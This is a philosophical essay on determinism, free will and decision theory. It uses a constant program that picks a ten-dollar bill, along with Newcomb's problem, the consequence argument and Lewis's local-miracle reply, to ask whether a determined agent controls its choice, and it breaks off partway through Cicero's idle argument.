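# Determinism, Free Will and Whether an Agent Controls a Decision Its Source Code Already Fixes

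## Determinism, fixed programs and the question of control

The problem of free will and determinism is how an agent can choose or control anything if earlier events and the laws of nature already settle what it will do. The problem is ancient, and most of the philosophy on it is about human beings. Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent ought to choose, faces the same difficulty. To pick the best of several acts, an agent has to consider what would happen if it did each of them, but an agent whose behavior is determined will only ever do one. The difficulty is easy to see in computer programs, because anyone can read the code that settles the output.

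Take an agent that must pick up either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, use this choice to bring out several of them. Here is a version with everything difficult left out:

```
def agent():
    value_of_five = 5
    value_of_ten = 10
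    if value_of_ten > value_of_five:
        return "take the ten"
    else:
        return "take the five"
```

A program that reads no keyboard, sensor or clock might return "take the ten" every time someone runs it. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) calls this a constant program because it has no parameters, so its code alone fixes its output. He asks what such an agent's decision is for if the output is "already" determined.

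The single line `return "take the ten"` would do just as well here, but the comparison in the longer program isn't quite idle. If the two numbers were swapped, the longer program would return "take the five", while the one-line program would still return "take the ten". But the program with the numbers swapped is a different program. The original was never going to return anything but "take the ten", and its last two lines never run. An optimising compiler would delete the comparison and keep only the answer, although it would have to carry out the comparison itself to do that. Something has to make the comparison, but it is hard to say in what sense the comparison selects one of two options when only one was ever going to be returned. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same worry about any agent that is part of its environment. Such an agent takes only one action, so it is unclear what "choosing"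 a better action than the rest could mean.

### Determinism and three things it is not

Much of this literature uses David Lewis's definition of determinism, which is stated in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way for things to be from the beginning of time to the end. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, counts a system of laws as deterministic when any two worlds that obey it perfectly are either exactly alike throughout time or not exactly alike through any stretch of it. In his words, they are "alike always or never". Two such worlds cannot match until Tuesday and then differ, and they cannot start out different and later become exactly alike. Given the laws, the state of the world at one time therefore fixes its state at every other time, earlier as well as later.

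Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from a looser definition, on which the way things are at one time fixes, by natural law, how they go afterward. This definition runs only forward in time, but Hoefer adds that deterministic physical theories can usually be read as deterministic in both directions. Programs usually can't be read that way. For example, nobody can tell from the output "take the ten" whether the numbers inside the program were 5 and 10 or 6 and 9.

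An agent is deterministic if its make-up and its inputs together fix what it does, and a constant program is the limiting case with no inputs. Both can exist in a universe that isn't deterministic. For example, a computer could run `agent()` faithfully in a world where atoms decay at random. Hoefer imagines a world that is deterministic except that, once in a thousand years in a region a thousand light years in radius, a particle appears from nowhere. Determinism is false in that world, but anyone who worried about free action would worry just as much. Whether our own world is deterministic is an open question, partly because quantum mechanics is deterministic on some interpretations and not on others.

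Fatalism is the thesis that some or all events will happen no matter what anyone does. Hoefer says the guarantee comes from the will of gods, their foreknowledge or some purpose built into the universe, whereas under determinism it comes only from laws and earlier states. A fatalist about the two bills would hold that the program outputs the ten whatever numbers it contains, which is true of the one-line program and false of `agent()`. People who confuse fatalism with determinism can reason themselves into bad choices. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. The argument ignores the effect of studying on his chance of passing. Determinism does not rescue the argument, because if the past and the laws settle that the student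 passes, they may well do so through his studying.

Determinism is also distinct from predictability, though Pierre-Simon Laplace's famous statement of determinism made the two hard to tell apart. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position at one instant and could calculate the whole future from them. According to Hoefer, later mathematical work showed that no intelligence inside a world remotely like ours could have the computing power for this, and chaotic systems make forecasts fail on a far smaller scale. Prediction doesn't require determinism either. A friend can be fairly sure that you will take the ten-dollar bill without holding any view about physics.

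Eternalism is the view that past, present and future events all exist equally. Physics gives it some support. Hoefer (2023) remarks in *Notes to Causal Determinism* that "the present" does not appear in any physical theory's description of the world. But eternalism is a claim about what exists, which is a separate question from what the laws and one state of the world entail. An eternalist can believe that no earlier state settles the results of some coin tosses, and someone who thinks that only the present exists can still be a determinist.

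### What would have happened

Both the student's mistake and its correction involve a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Lewis gives an example in which the same supposition leads to opposite conclusions. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis calls the second line of thought back-tracking, because it revises the past to fit the supposition. He allows that this is appropriate in some conversations, but holds that on the standard reading we keep the past as it was and work out what follows.

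Determinism makes the standard reading awkward, because it is contradictory to suppose that a determined agent acted differently while the past and the laws stayed exactly the same. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that the usual theory must let either the laws or the distant past be different. Lewis lets the laws differ slightly, so that a small "local miracle" that the actual laws forbid occurs shortly before the act.

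With a constant program, a different output is logically impossible as well as physically impossible. For `agent()` to return "take the five" while running exactly as written, ten would have to be no greater than five. A counterfactual with a logically impossible "if" part is called a counterpossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a theory of good decisions for deterministic programs needs an account of counterpossibles. Some of them sound sensible. For example, we can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose answers are quick to check were also quick to solve), and Soares and Fallenstein think the description would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. But in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so formal deduction alone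 gives no reason to prefer one counterpossible to another.

### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that shows how much can depend on how we read "if I did this". The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will change what is in the boxes.

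| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the bottom figure is $1,000 more than the top one, so decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates. The student who would not study also had a dominance argument, but it failed because studying affects passing. Here the act does not affect the forecast, so the argument does not have that particular flaw.

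Two theories of rational choice divide over the case. Both tell an agent to maximise expected value: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, and add up. They differ over which probability to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the result given that the agent performs the act, so that the best act is the one it would be best news to learn of. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work the case for a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

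- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent therefore takes one box. With these payoffs, it would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose expected causal consequences are best. In the version McNamara prefers, the agent uses the probability of a counterfactual: how likely is it that this result would follow if I did this? On the standard, non-back-tracking reading, the forecast would have been the same whichever act the agent performed. So the chance that the opaque box is full is a single number, p, and it goes into both sums:

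- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the probability p that the opaque box contains $1 million, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. If the agent is sure that it will do so and trusts the predictor's record, it should set p at 0.01. It then expects the opaque box to be empty, but still values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000.

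One-boxers point out that they end up with the money. Causal decision theorists reply, as Weirich reports, that the problem is odd and rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that the problem is unfair, since the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent reasons.

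EDT also faces an objection. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. For an agent who enjoys smoking, lighting up would then be evidence that she will get cancer, but would not cause it. If smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, the same figures as before, then under EDT she should refrain for the same reason she should one-box. Most people find this absurd. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence, so smoking adds none.

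None of this requires determinism, since a predictor can be right 99% of the time about an agent whose acts are partly random. But determinism makes good prediction easier to imagine, because a predictor who has the source code of a constant program can run it.

### Freedom, control and choice

The puzzle about `agent()` raises at least three separate questions: whether the agent is free, whether it controls the outcome, and what it should choose.

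Debate about determinism has traditionally focused on free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003) defines incompatibilism as the thesis that the truth of determinism rules out free will. Compatibilists deny this, though they need not believe that determinism is true. Since philosophers typically take free will to be necessary for moral responsibility, the dispute is sometimes about responsibility instead, as the same encyclopedia's *Compatibilism* (2004) notes. The main incompatibilist argument starts from the premise that nobody has any power over the distant past or the laws of nature, and concludes that nobody has power over what follows from them. Many of the replies concern what it means to say that someone could have done otherwise.

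Control is a more modest notion than free will, since a thermostat controls the temperature of a room and nobody thinks it free. Whether a determined process controls anything depends on what distinguishes a controller from any other link in a chain of causes, and on whether controlling an outcome requires changing it. Programs without inputs are a hard case because there is nothing anyone can adjust to change their output. Nesov nevertheless argues that an agent can control such a program through what the agent can infer about the program's output from its own decision. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, also begins with deterministic programs and tries to recover a usable sense of "could" from them. If these proposals work, an agent might also control its copies, or even a forecast somebody made yesterday.

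Neither of these settles what the agent should choose. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT can agree with a follower of CDT that the agent has no control over the opaque box, and still take only that box, leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares also favour one-boxing, but because they think the forecast depends, though not causally, on the output of the agent's decision procedure. An agent's knowledge of its own choices raises further problems. If the agent gives one of its acts a probability of zero, EDT has no conditional probability with which to evaluate that act, and an agent that can prove what it will do may also prove strange things about the acts it won't perform.

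McNamara describes a bet on determinism in which you win $1 if the past and the laws of nature determine that you accept the bet, and lose $1 if they don't. It seems that anyone certain of determinism should accept, because accepting guarantees a win. Yet following classic CDT leads to bad choices in bets much like this one.

Whether someone is free could still affect what we conclude about their choice. Some philosophers hold that nobody facing such a bet can see herself as free, and that the bets are therefore not real decision problems. If so, a bad recommendation in one of them would be no objection to CDT. McNamara disagrees, and assumes that a person certain of determinism can regard herself as free in some non-trivial sense. The question matters less for `agent()`, because a programmer who wanted the most money and found that it returned "take the five" would correct the code without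 first deciding whether the program was free.

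## The argument that a determined agent has no choice

The best-known argument for incompatibilism is the consequence argument. Carl Ginet gave a version of it in 1966, and Peter van Inwagen gave another in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975). Van Inwagen's book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) has three formal versions and a short informal one. According to the informal version, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so their consequences, including what we do today, are not up to us either.

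### The operator and the transfer rule

The third formal version uses an operator, N. "Np" is short for "p is true, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". Writing □p for "it is logically necessary that p", van Inwagen gave N two rules:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha is the claim that nobody has a choice about truths of logic. Beta, the transfer rule, is the claim that if nobody has a choice about one fact, and nobody has a choice about whether that fact leads to a second, then nobody has a choice about the second. In van Inwagen's example, nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes in the year 2000, or about whether such an explosion would end all life on earth that year. By Beta, nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends that year.

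Now let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any agents, let L be all the laws of nature joined together, and let P be any truth you like, such as that David Lewis kept his hand down during a vote at a department meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the argument out in seven lines:

1. □((H & L) → P). This is what determinism amounts to.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This is line 1 rearranged.
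3. N(H → (L → P)), from 2 by alpha.
4. NH. Premise: nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by beta.
6. NL. Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by beta.

Since P could have been any truth at all, it follows that nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

The consequence argument avoids a fallacy that a fatalist might commit. The fatalist argues that, necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. Since it is true, the fatalist concludes, it will rain of necessity. This doesn't follow, because the necessity applies to the conditional and not to the rain. The conclusion of the consequence argument leaves P contingent, since the past and the laws could, in the broadly logical sense, have been different. It does require that having no choice be enough like necessity for beta to be valid.

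The argument is shorter for a program such as `agent()`, the constant program that compares 5 with 10 and returns "take the ten". Let C be the statement that a certain machine runs this code correctly, and let O be the statement that it outputs "take the ten".

1. □(C → O), because the code implies the output.
2. N(C → O), from 1 by alpha.
3. NC. Premise: the agent has no choice about its code or about the machine's running it.
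4. NO, from 2 and 3 by beta.

In this version, Np should mean that the agent itself has no choice about whether p. Van Inwagen's operator covers everyone who has ever lived, which is why H describes a time before there were agents. That is too broad here, because somebody wrote `agent()` and presumably had a choice about what to write.

An even shorter argument concerns the code rather than the machine. Let R be the statement that `agent()`, executed exactly as written, returns "take the ten". R is true as a matter of logic and arithmetic, so NR follows by alpha, without beta or any premise about the past, the laws or the machine.

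### The coin that nobody tossed

Beta is invalid as van Inwagen first stated it. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed this in 1996 by deriving a consequence from alpha and beta together. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) gives the full derivation. Suppose that Np and Nq. It is a truth of logic that p → (q → (p & q)), so alpha gives N(p → (q → (p & q))). Applying beta to this and Np gives N(q → (p & q)), and applying beta again with Nq gives N(p & q). So if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. Logicians call this principle agglomeration.

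McKay and Johnson's counterexample is a fair coin that nobody tossed, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. But somebody did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because they could have tossed it. Agglomeration therefore fails. Alpha and beta together entail agglomeration, and alpha looks valid, so beta must be invalid, as van Inwagen conceded in 2000.

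According to *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022), the counterexample works only on a certain reading of "no choice about", and only if we reject the principle that a supposition p always settles any statement q one way or the other, so that q would have been true if p had been true, or else would have been false. On Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals, that principle holds and beta is valid. If the principle holds, there is a fact about how the coin would have landed if it had been tossed. Suppose it would have landed heads. Then somebody was able to toss it, and it would have landed heads if they had, so in one sense they had a choice about whether it landed heads.

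Van Inwagen's repair changes the meaning of N and doesn't rely on Stalnaker. He now calls a truth *untouchable* if nobody is or ever has been able to do something such that, if they did it, that truth might be false. The coin is no longer a counterexample. The truth that it didn't land heads was never untouchable, because someone was able to toss it, and if they had, it might have landed heads.

Van Inwagen has said he is rather less sure of the new rule than he once was of the old one. Hausmann thinks he should be more confident, and proves the new rule from a small part of the standard logic of counterfactuals. A truth is untouchable just when it would still be true if anyone did anything they are able to do. Suppose that p and "if p then q" are both untouchable. Take any person and anything she is able to do. If she did it, p and "if p then q" would both still be true, so q would be true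 as well. Since this holds for every person and every such act, q is untouchable.

Other philosophers have kept the old definition of N and weakened the rule, so that lack of choice transfers from p to q only when p logically implies q. The argument then needs a single premise that no one has a choice about the past and the laws taken together. This may be a stronger assumption than two separate premises, because, as the coin example shows, someone can have no choice about either of two facts and still have a choice about their conjunction. The program version needs only the weakened rule, since the code of `agent()` logically implies its output.

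Once the logic is repaired, the remaining dispute is over whether the past and the laws really are beyond anyone's control. *Ginet's Principle* (van Inwagen 2025) gives a version of the argument that doesn't use the transfer rule, but it faces the same dispute. Van Inwagen calls a possible world a "might-world" if someone is able to do something such that, if they did it, that world might be the actual one. He assumes that every might-world has our laws and shares at least one momentary state with our world. If determinism is true, only the actual world meets both conditions, so nobody is able to do anything that would make a different world actual. Van Inwagen describes the two assumptions as substantive metaphysical theses. He thinks the one about the past is self-evident, but doesn't expect to convince people who reject it.

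### Lewis's reply

Lewis answered the argument in his 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". He asks us to suppose that determinism is true and that he kept his hand down at a meeting but was able to raise it. If he had raised it, either the remote past or the laws would have been different. According to the argument, this means he was able to change the past or the laws, which is absurd, so he was not able to raise his hand.

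Lewis thinks that this runs together two abilities, which we can call the weak and the strong ability to break a law:

- Someone has the weak ability if she can perform an act that would have to be accompanied by a breach of some law, whether or not the act was responsible for the breach.
- Someone has the strong ability if she can perform an act that would be responsible for the breach, either by breaking the law itself or by causing another event that broke it.

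Nobody has the strong ability. *Local Miracle Compatibilism* (Beebee 2003) gives the example of throwing a stone faster than light, which we plainly can't do and which would itself be a law-breaking event. But Lewis holds that a compatibilist is committed only to the weak ability, and his account of counterfactuals explains why.

According to that account, if Lewis had raised his hand, the past would have been exactly the same until shortly before he decided to. Then a local miracle would have occurred, perhaps the firing of a neuron that in fact did not fire. He would then have decided to vote and raised his hand, all in accordance with the laws. The event counts as a miracle because it would break our laws, although the very slightly different laws of the world in which it happens permit it.

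In a review of van Inwagen's *Thinking about Free Will*, Graham (2017) places the miracle before the raising of the hand. The miracle helps to cause the hand to go up, but the hand's going up is not the miracle and does not cause it. So Lewis could have been able to raise his hand without being able to make a law-breaking event happen.

A compatibilist can draw the same distinction without appealing to miracles. Some philosophers evaluate counterfactuals by keeping the laws exactly as they are, so if Lewis had acted differently, the past would have been at least somewhat different all the way back to the Big Bang. The compatibilist can reply that Lewis was able to do something such that, if he had done it, the past would have been different, but that he was not able to cause the past to be different. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the choice between the two accounts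 depends on how we evaluate counterfactuals, not on what we think about free will.

The consequence argument therefore has either a disputed premise or a disputed rule, depending on what "no choice about p" means. If it means that p is untouchable, the transfer rule is valid, but Lewis's reply amounts to denying that the laws are untouchable. If it means that nobody is able to cause p to be false, which is roughly how John Martin Fischer reads it in *Freedom and Miracles*, it is very hard to deny that we have no choice about the past and the laws. But the transfer rule is then in doubt, because by raising his hand Lewis would have made it false that his hand stayed down without making any law false. Hausmann has argued that the rule does fail on readings like this, where falsifying a statement means being part of the explanation of its falsity.

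### Whether the weak ability is too thin

Van Inwagen's main objection is that even the weak ability is incredible. In his example, it is five o'clock, and the past and the laws of nature already settle that Tim will drink a third martini at 7:07. A compatibilist who believes in determinism says that Tim is able to stop at two. But Tim won't stop at two unless something happens between five o'clock and 7:07 that is already causally impossible at five. Van Inwagen holds that anyone able to prevent a causally determined event is able to work miracles.

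He adds that a power can be miraculous even if the laws of nature do not rule out the act in general. His being in Jerusalem thirty seconds from now would not violate those laws, since he might have set out earlier. But if he is nowhere near Jerusalem and says he can be there in thirty seconds, he is claiming that he can perform a miracle.

Graham answers that our intuitions are about making things happen. When I break a window, I do something that causes it to break, and when I raise my arm, my action is itself the raising of my arm. We obviously can't make a miracle happen in either of these ways. But we hardly ever think about whether we can do something that a miracle would have had to precede, so it isn't obvious that we can't.

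Graham supports this with a case that doesn't assume determinism. Alice has a button in front of her but doesn't press it, because she has no desire to. She says she was of course able to press it. If she had pressed it, she would have wanted to, since otherwise she would have had no reason to press it. So Alice was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the recent past would have been slightly different. Van Inwagen would say that she wasn't able to press the button, because she had no desire to. Graham finds it more plausible that someone can be able to do a thing without wanting to do it, and surely that is right about Alice. But the different past in her case breaks no laws, so the case makes the weak ability to break a law seem less strange only by analogy.

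Van Inwagen also has an example in which you believe in determinism and free will, and are convinced that next week you will answer "Yes" to an important question. A friend whose life depends on the answer begs you to promise to say "No". You reply that you can't honestly promise, because you wouldn't be able to keep your word. But your friend is a compatibilist too and points out that, on your shared view, you may be able to say "No". You could answer that it is dishonest to promise what you are sure you won't do, whether or not you are able to do it. This explains why you don't promise, but your friend will probably still want to know why you don't just decide to say "No".

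Van Inwagen doesn't regard any of this as a refutation. He advises compatibilists to accept the consequence and argue that it is harmless. They can say that the miracles would be tiny and won't occur, because it is also determined that Tim won't use his ability to stop at two. On their behalf, van Inwagen compares Tim to a window pane that is causally determined never to break. If a brick struck the pane, it would break, and in that case it would not have been determined never to break.

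Still, Lewis's reply is incomplete. He explains what follows if Tim is able to stop at two, but doesn't show that Tim is able to. For van Inwagen to arrive in Jerusalem in thirty seconds, the past or the laws would also have to be different, and he is not able to do that. We need an account of ability that distinguishes the two cases. Beebee comes to a similar conclusion in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*. She defends Lewis against van Inwagen's complaint, but argues that Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that we really are able to perform miracles. She thinks he needs a broadly conditional account of abilities to fix this.

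### Conditional and dispositional accounts of ability

On the simplest account of this kind, the conditional analysis, a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried, or, in another version, if she chose to. This distinguishes Tim, who would succeed if he tried to stop at two, from van Inwagen, who would fail if he tried to reach Jerusalem in thirty seconds. Ability in this sense is also compatible with determinism, because it can be true that a person would have raised her hand if she had tried, even though the past and the laws of nature settled that she wouldn't try.

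Compatibilists once used the analysis against beta. They argued that the premises are true, because anyone who tried to change the laws or the past would fail, but that the conclusion is false, because people whose actions are determined often would act differently if they tried. Incompatibilists replied that beta was more plausible than any such analysis. Hausmann's proof shows that the repaired rule is valid whatever "able" means, so the analysis can't be used against it in this way. Someone who accepts the analysis now has to deny one of the premises, and so needs Lewis's reply as well.

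But the analysis counts people as able to do things they can't do. In a 1968 example by Keith Lehrer, a man is offered a bowl of red candies but has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to, so he seems unable to take one. We could require that he also be able to choose it, but then we have to explain that ability too. If it means that he would choose the candy if he chose to choose it, the same question arises about that further choice. Incompatibilists think that determinism leaves all of us in this man's position, since it rules out our choosing anything other than what we do choose.

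The analysis can also be too strict. In J. L. Austin's 1956 example, a golfer misses a very short putt. He has tried and failed, but he may be right to kick himself because he could have holed it.

More recent accounts use dispositions in place of a bare "if". A glass wrapped in packing foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if dropped. Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Smith and Michael Fara have each defended views of this family. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) sums these up as the view that an agent has the ability to do something if and only if the agent is disposed to do it when trying to, or when otherwise properly motivated. This fits the golfer well, because missing one putt doesn't take away a general disposition to hole short ones. Determinism doesn't seem to threaten dispositions, since nobody thinks glasses would stop being fragile if physicists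 established that the laws are deterministic.

Vetter and Jaster argue that the new accounts inherit some of the old problems. The candy case seems to be one of them, since the man may well be disposed to take a red candy when he tries to, but he can't try. A compatibilist can answer that choosing should depend on reasons in the same way that acting depends on choosing. Most of us would choose differently if we had different reasons, and we can examine our reasons and sometimes revise them. The man with the aversion wouldn't take the candy even if he had an excellent reason to, whereas Tim would put the glass down if he remembered that he had to drive home. This answer won't satisfy an incompatibilist, who wants to know whether Tim could have remembered, given the actual past and laws of nature. According to *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, incompatibilists tend to reject these analyses for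 abilities that people exercise as well as for those they don't.

### When the fixed facts are logical

Lewis's reply works for a computer running `agent()` about as well as it works for Lewis. In binary, ten is 1010, and flipping the first digit leaves 0010, which is two. Suppose that the machine had output "take the five". Then, on Lewis's account, everything would have been the same until shortly beforehand, when a small miracle might have flipped that digit in memory. The machine would have gone on to compare two with five, quite lawfully, and would have output "take the five". The output would not have caused the miracle. So the argument that the machine's output is fixed by facts beyond its control is open to the same objection as the argument about the raised hand. (Local miracles bring other difficulties when somebody bets on the laws themselves.)

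But even in the world with the flipped digit, `agent()` returns "take the ten" when executed as written. The miracle only makes the machine fail to execute it that way, and no breach of the laws of nature, however large, would change what the code returns when executed as written.

The distinction between the weak and strong senses fails here. On Lewis's theory, any counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is trivially true. So it is true that if this code had returned "take the five", arithmetic would have been different, and also true that if it had, it would thereby have *caused* arithmetic to be different. Lewis's reply works only if the first kind of statement is true and the second is false.

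One response is that if the agent had output "take the five", it would have had different code, just as Lewis would have had a different past on the rival theory of counterfactuals. This is consistent, but Lewis would still have been Lewis if one neuron had fired differently, whereas replacing the 10 in a program with a 2 makes it a different program. Anyone who gives this response therefore has to say that the agent is distinct from its code and could have had different code.

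Another response is to reject alpha, the rule that nobody has a choice about logical truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule as seemingly uncontroversial, but cites a 2017 paper by Jack Spencer for doubts about it. Rejecting it probably means giving up the principle that we can do only what is possible, which Hausmann assumes in defending his proof. One could also reject Lewis's treatment of counterpossibles. Berto and colleagues, whom Hausmann cites, hold that some counterpossibles are false, and on a theory like theirs the weak and strong senses might differ again. Such a theory would still need an account of which counterpossibles about the program are true.

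The conditional and dispositional accounts face a related difficulty, because the code can't calculate that the five is worth more. Some theorists of decision procedures use "could" simply as a label for the options that a procedure compares, and it is natural to say that `agent()` would have returned "take the five" if it had calculated a higher value for the five, but that "if" is impossible too. A program that took the two values as inputs would have a disposition to choose the more valuable bill, and anyone could test it by giving it other numbers. `agent()` takes no inputs, so nobody can run that test without editing the code.

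## Controlling a decision and changing it

The future can't be changed, whether or not determinism is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Timeless Control* (2008) that nobody ever changes what happens at a given moment, so control can't require changing it. People who think that determinism takes away control often rely on that requirement. They argue that if what I will do tomorrow is already settled, I can't change it and therefore don't control it.

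### The lamp at 7:02

In Yudkowsky's example, a lamp is off at 7:00, he flips the switch at 7:01, and the lamp is fully bright at 7:02. Saying that the lamp changed between 7:00 and 7:02 only means that it was in different states at those two times. Its state at 7:02 did not change, because the lamp has only one state at that moment.

If someone could change a single moment, the lamp at 7:02 would have to be off first and on afterward. "First" and "afterward" can't be times on an ordinary clock, because the clock reads 7:02 in both cases. There would have to be a second kind of time, which Yudkowsky calls meta-time. The lamp at 7:02 would be off at 3:00 meta-time and on at 3:01 meta-time. But the lamp at 7:02 and 3:00 meta-time is also in only one state, which never changes. Anyone who thinks that controlling a state means changing it would then need a third kind of time, then a fourth, and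 so on.

Adding a second kind of time, meta-time, doesn't save the standard that controlling something requires changing it. If meta-time existed, the lamp's state at 7:02 would change from one meta-moment to the next, and a person who could bring that about would have an extraordinary power. But she still couldn't change the lamp's whole history across both kinds of time, so by the same standard she wouldn't control that history. Adding more kinds of time only moves the problem, which is a good reason to give up the standard. On Yudkowsky's view, we determine what happens at a single moment and don't change it. The lamp is on at 7:02 because he flipped the switch, and it would have been off if he hadn't.

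The regress doesn't depend on determinism. Even if nothing had caused Yudkowsky to flip the switch, the lamp would have been in only one state at 7:02. Cicero made a similar point about statements in *De Fato* (44 BC, translated by H. Rackham, 1942). If "he will come" is true, it is as unalterable as "he has come". He thought that philosophers who say a truth about the future can't become false are only explaining what words mean, and are not committed to fate. But he also thought that an everlasting series of causes would leave the mind without free will. So an incompatibilist can agree with Yudkowsky about the lamp.

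Philosophers draw the same distinction when they discuss time travel. In Gabriel Uzquiano's *Free Will*, a traveler leaves a footprint in the Pleistocene, and it fossilizes. The traveler has affected the past, because the visit caused the footprint, but hasn't changed the past, because there was never a version of it without the footprint.

### What a person can change

Yudkowsky has an account of what we mean when we say that we changed what was going to happen. If a rock is rolling down a hill, we can calculate that it would roll to the bottom if nobody interfered. Yudkowsky calls this the rock's future-in-isolation. If you stop the rock halfway down, its future-in-isolation is now to stay where it is. If somebody later tips it over, its future-in-isolation is to roll to the bottom again.

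The rock's future-in-isolation has therefore changed twice. It can change because it is a property of the rock at a particular time, like the lamp's brightness. The actual future hasn't changed. If you were going to stop the rock at 7:01, it was never true that the rock would roll uninterrupted from 7:00 to the bottom.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett relies on the same ambiguity in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a 2003 interview with Reason. Someone throws a baseball at your head, and you see it and duck. The ball was "going to" hit you in the sense that it would have if you had stayed still. In another sense it was not going to hit you, because a complete and true history of the world would not include the impact.

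A system's future-in-isolation depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the rock alone, you change its future by stopping it. If the system is the rock, the hill and you, its future-in-isolation at 7:00 may already include your stopping the rock, in which case you haven't changed that future. The same is true of decisions. A man who reaches for another drink and then remembers that he has to drive home changes what his thirst alone would have led to, but he doesn't change what he actually does.

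The universe has nothing outside it, so its future-in-isolation is its future. Yudkowsky adds that a free will outside physics wouldn't help, because physics and free will would together form a larger system that fully determined the future. This claim is too strong, since the larger system might not be deterministic, but it would still have only one actual history, with nothing outside to alter it.

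### "It was already determined"

Yudkowsky suspects that people who say this imagine determinism as something that acted in advance. He calls it the Determinator. At 6:00 it writes down that you will decide at 7:00 to turn on the lamp and, separately, that the lamp will be on at 7:02.

We can draw this mistake as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. In the mistaken graph, arrows run from determinism to both your decision and the lamp, but none runs from your decision to the lamp. Your decision and the lamp would still be correlated, as a falling barometer and a storm are, because low air pressure causes both of those. On this graph, leaving the switch alone wouldn't keep the lamp off, just as holding the barometer's needle in place won't stop the storm.

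In the correct graph, one arrow runs from the past to your decision and another from your decision to the lamp. If we suppose a different decision and follow the arrows, the lamp is different too. Determinism is a fact about the arrows, not a separate cause in the graph. It means that the causes leave only one possible effect.

Some people make the mistake without imagining a Determinator. They think that if someone could calculate the future from the distant past, the present must have no influence, so they draw an arrow from the past straight to the future. Yudkowsky objects that causes act only on their immediate surroundings in space and time. He also says that calculating the future from the past requires calculating something exactly like the present along the way, including your decision. His first objection is stronger. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a century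 without calculating its position on every day until then, but the planet still has to pass through all the places in between.

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, explain the confusion using two conditions we look for when we say one event caused another. Suppose Betty trips Arthur and he falls. Her tripping him was *sufficient* if he falls in every similar situation in which she trips him. It was *necessary* if he stays up in every similar situation in which she doesn't. If determinism is true, the state of the universe long before Betty was born was, given the laws, sufficient for Arthur's fall. But we can't infer from this whether he would have fallen if she hadn't tripped him. Taylor and Dennett also use the distinction against a version of the consequence argument about the power to cause things, though Johan Gustafsson argues in *Dennett and Taylor's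 Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument* (2020) that their reply fails against a better version.

### The idle argument

The student who saw no point in studying was repeating what ancient philosophers called the idle argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing. Cicero gives it as advice to someone who is ill:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
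2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

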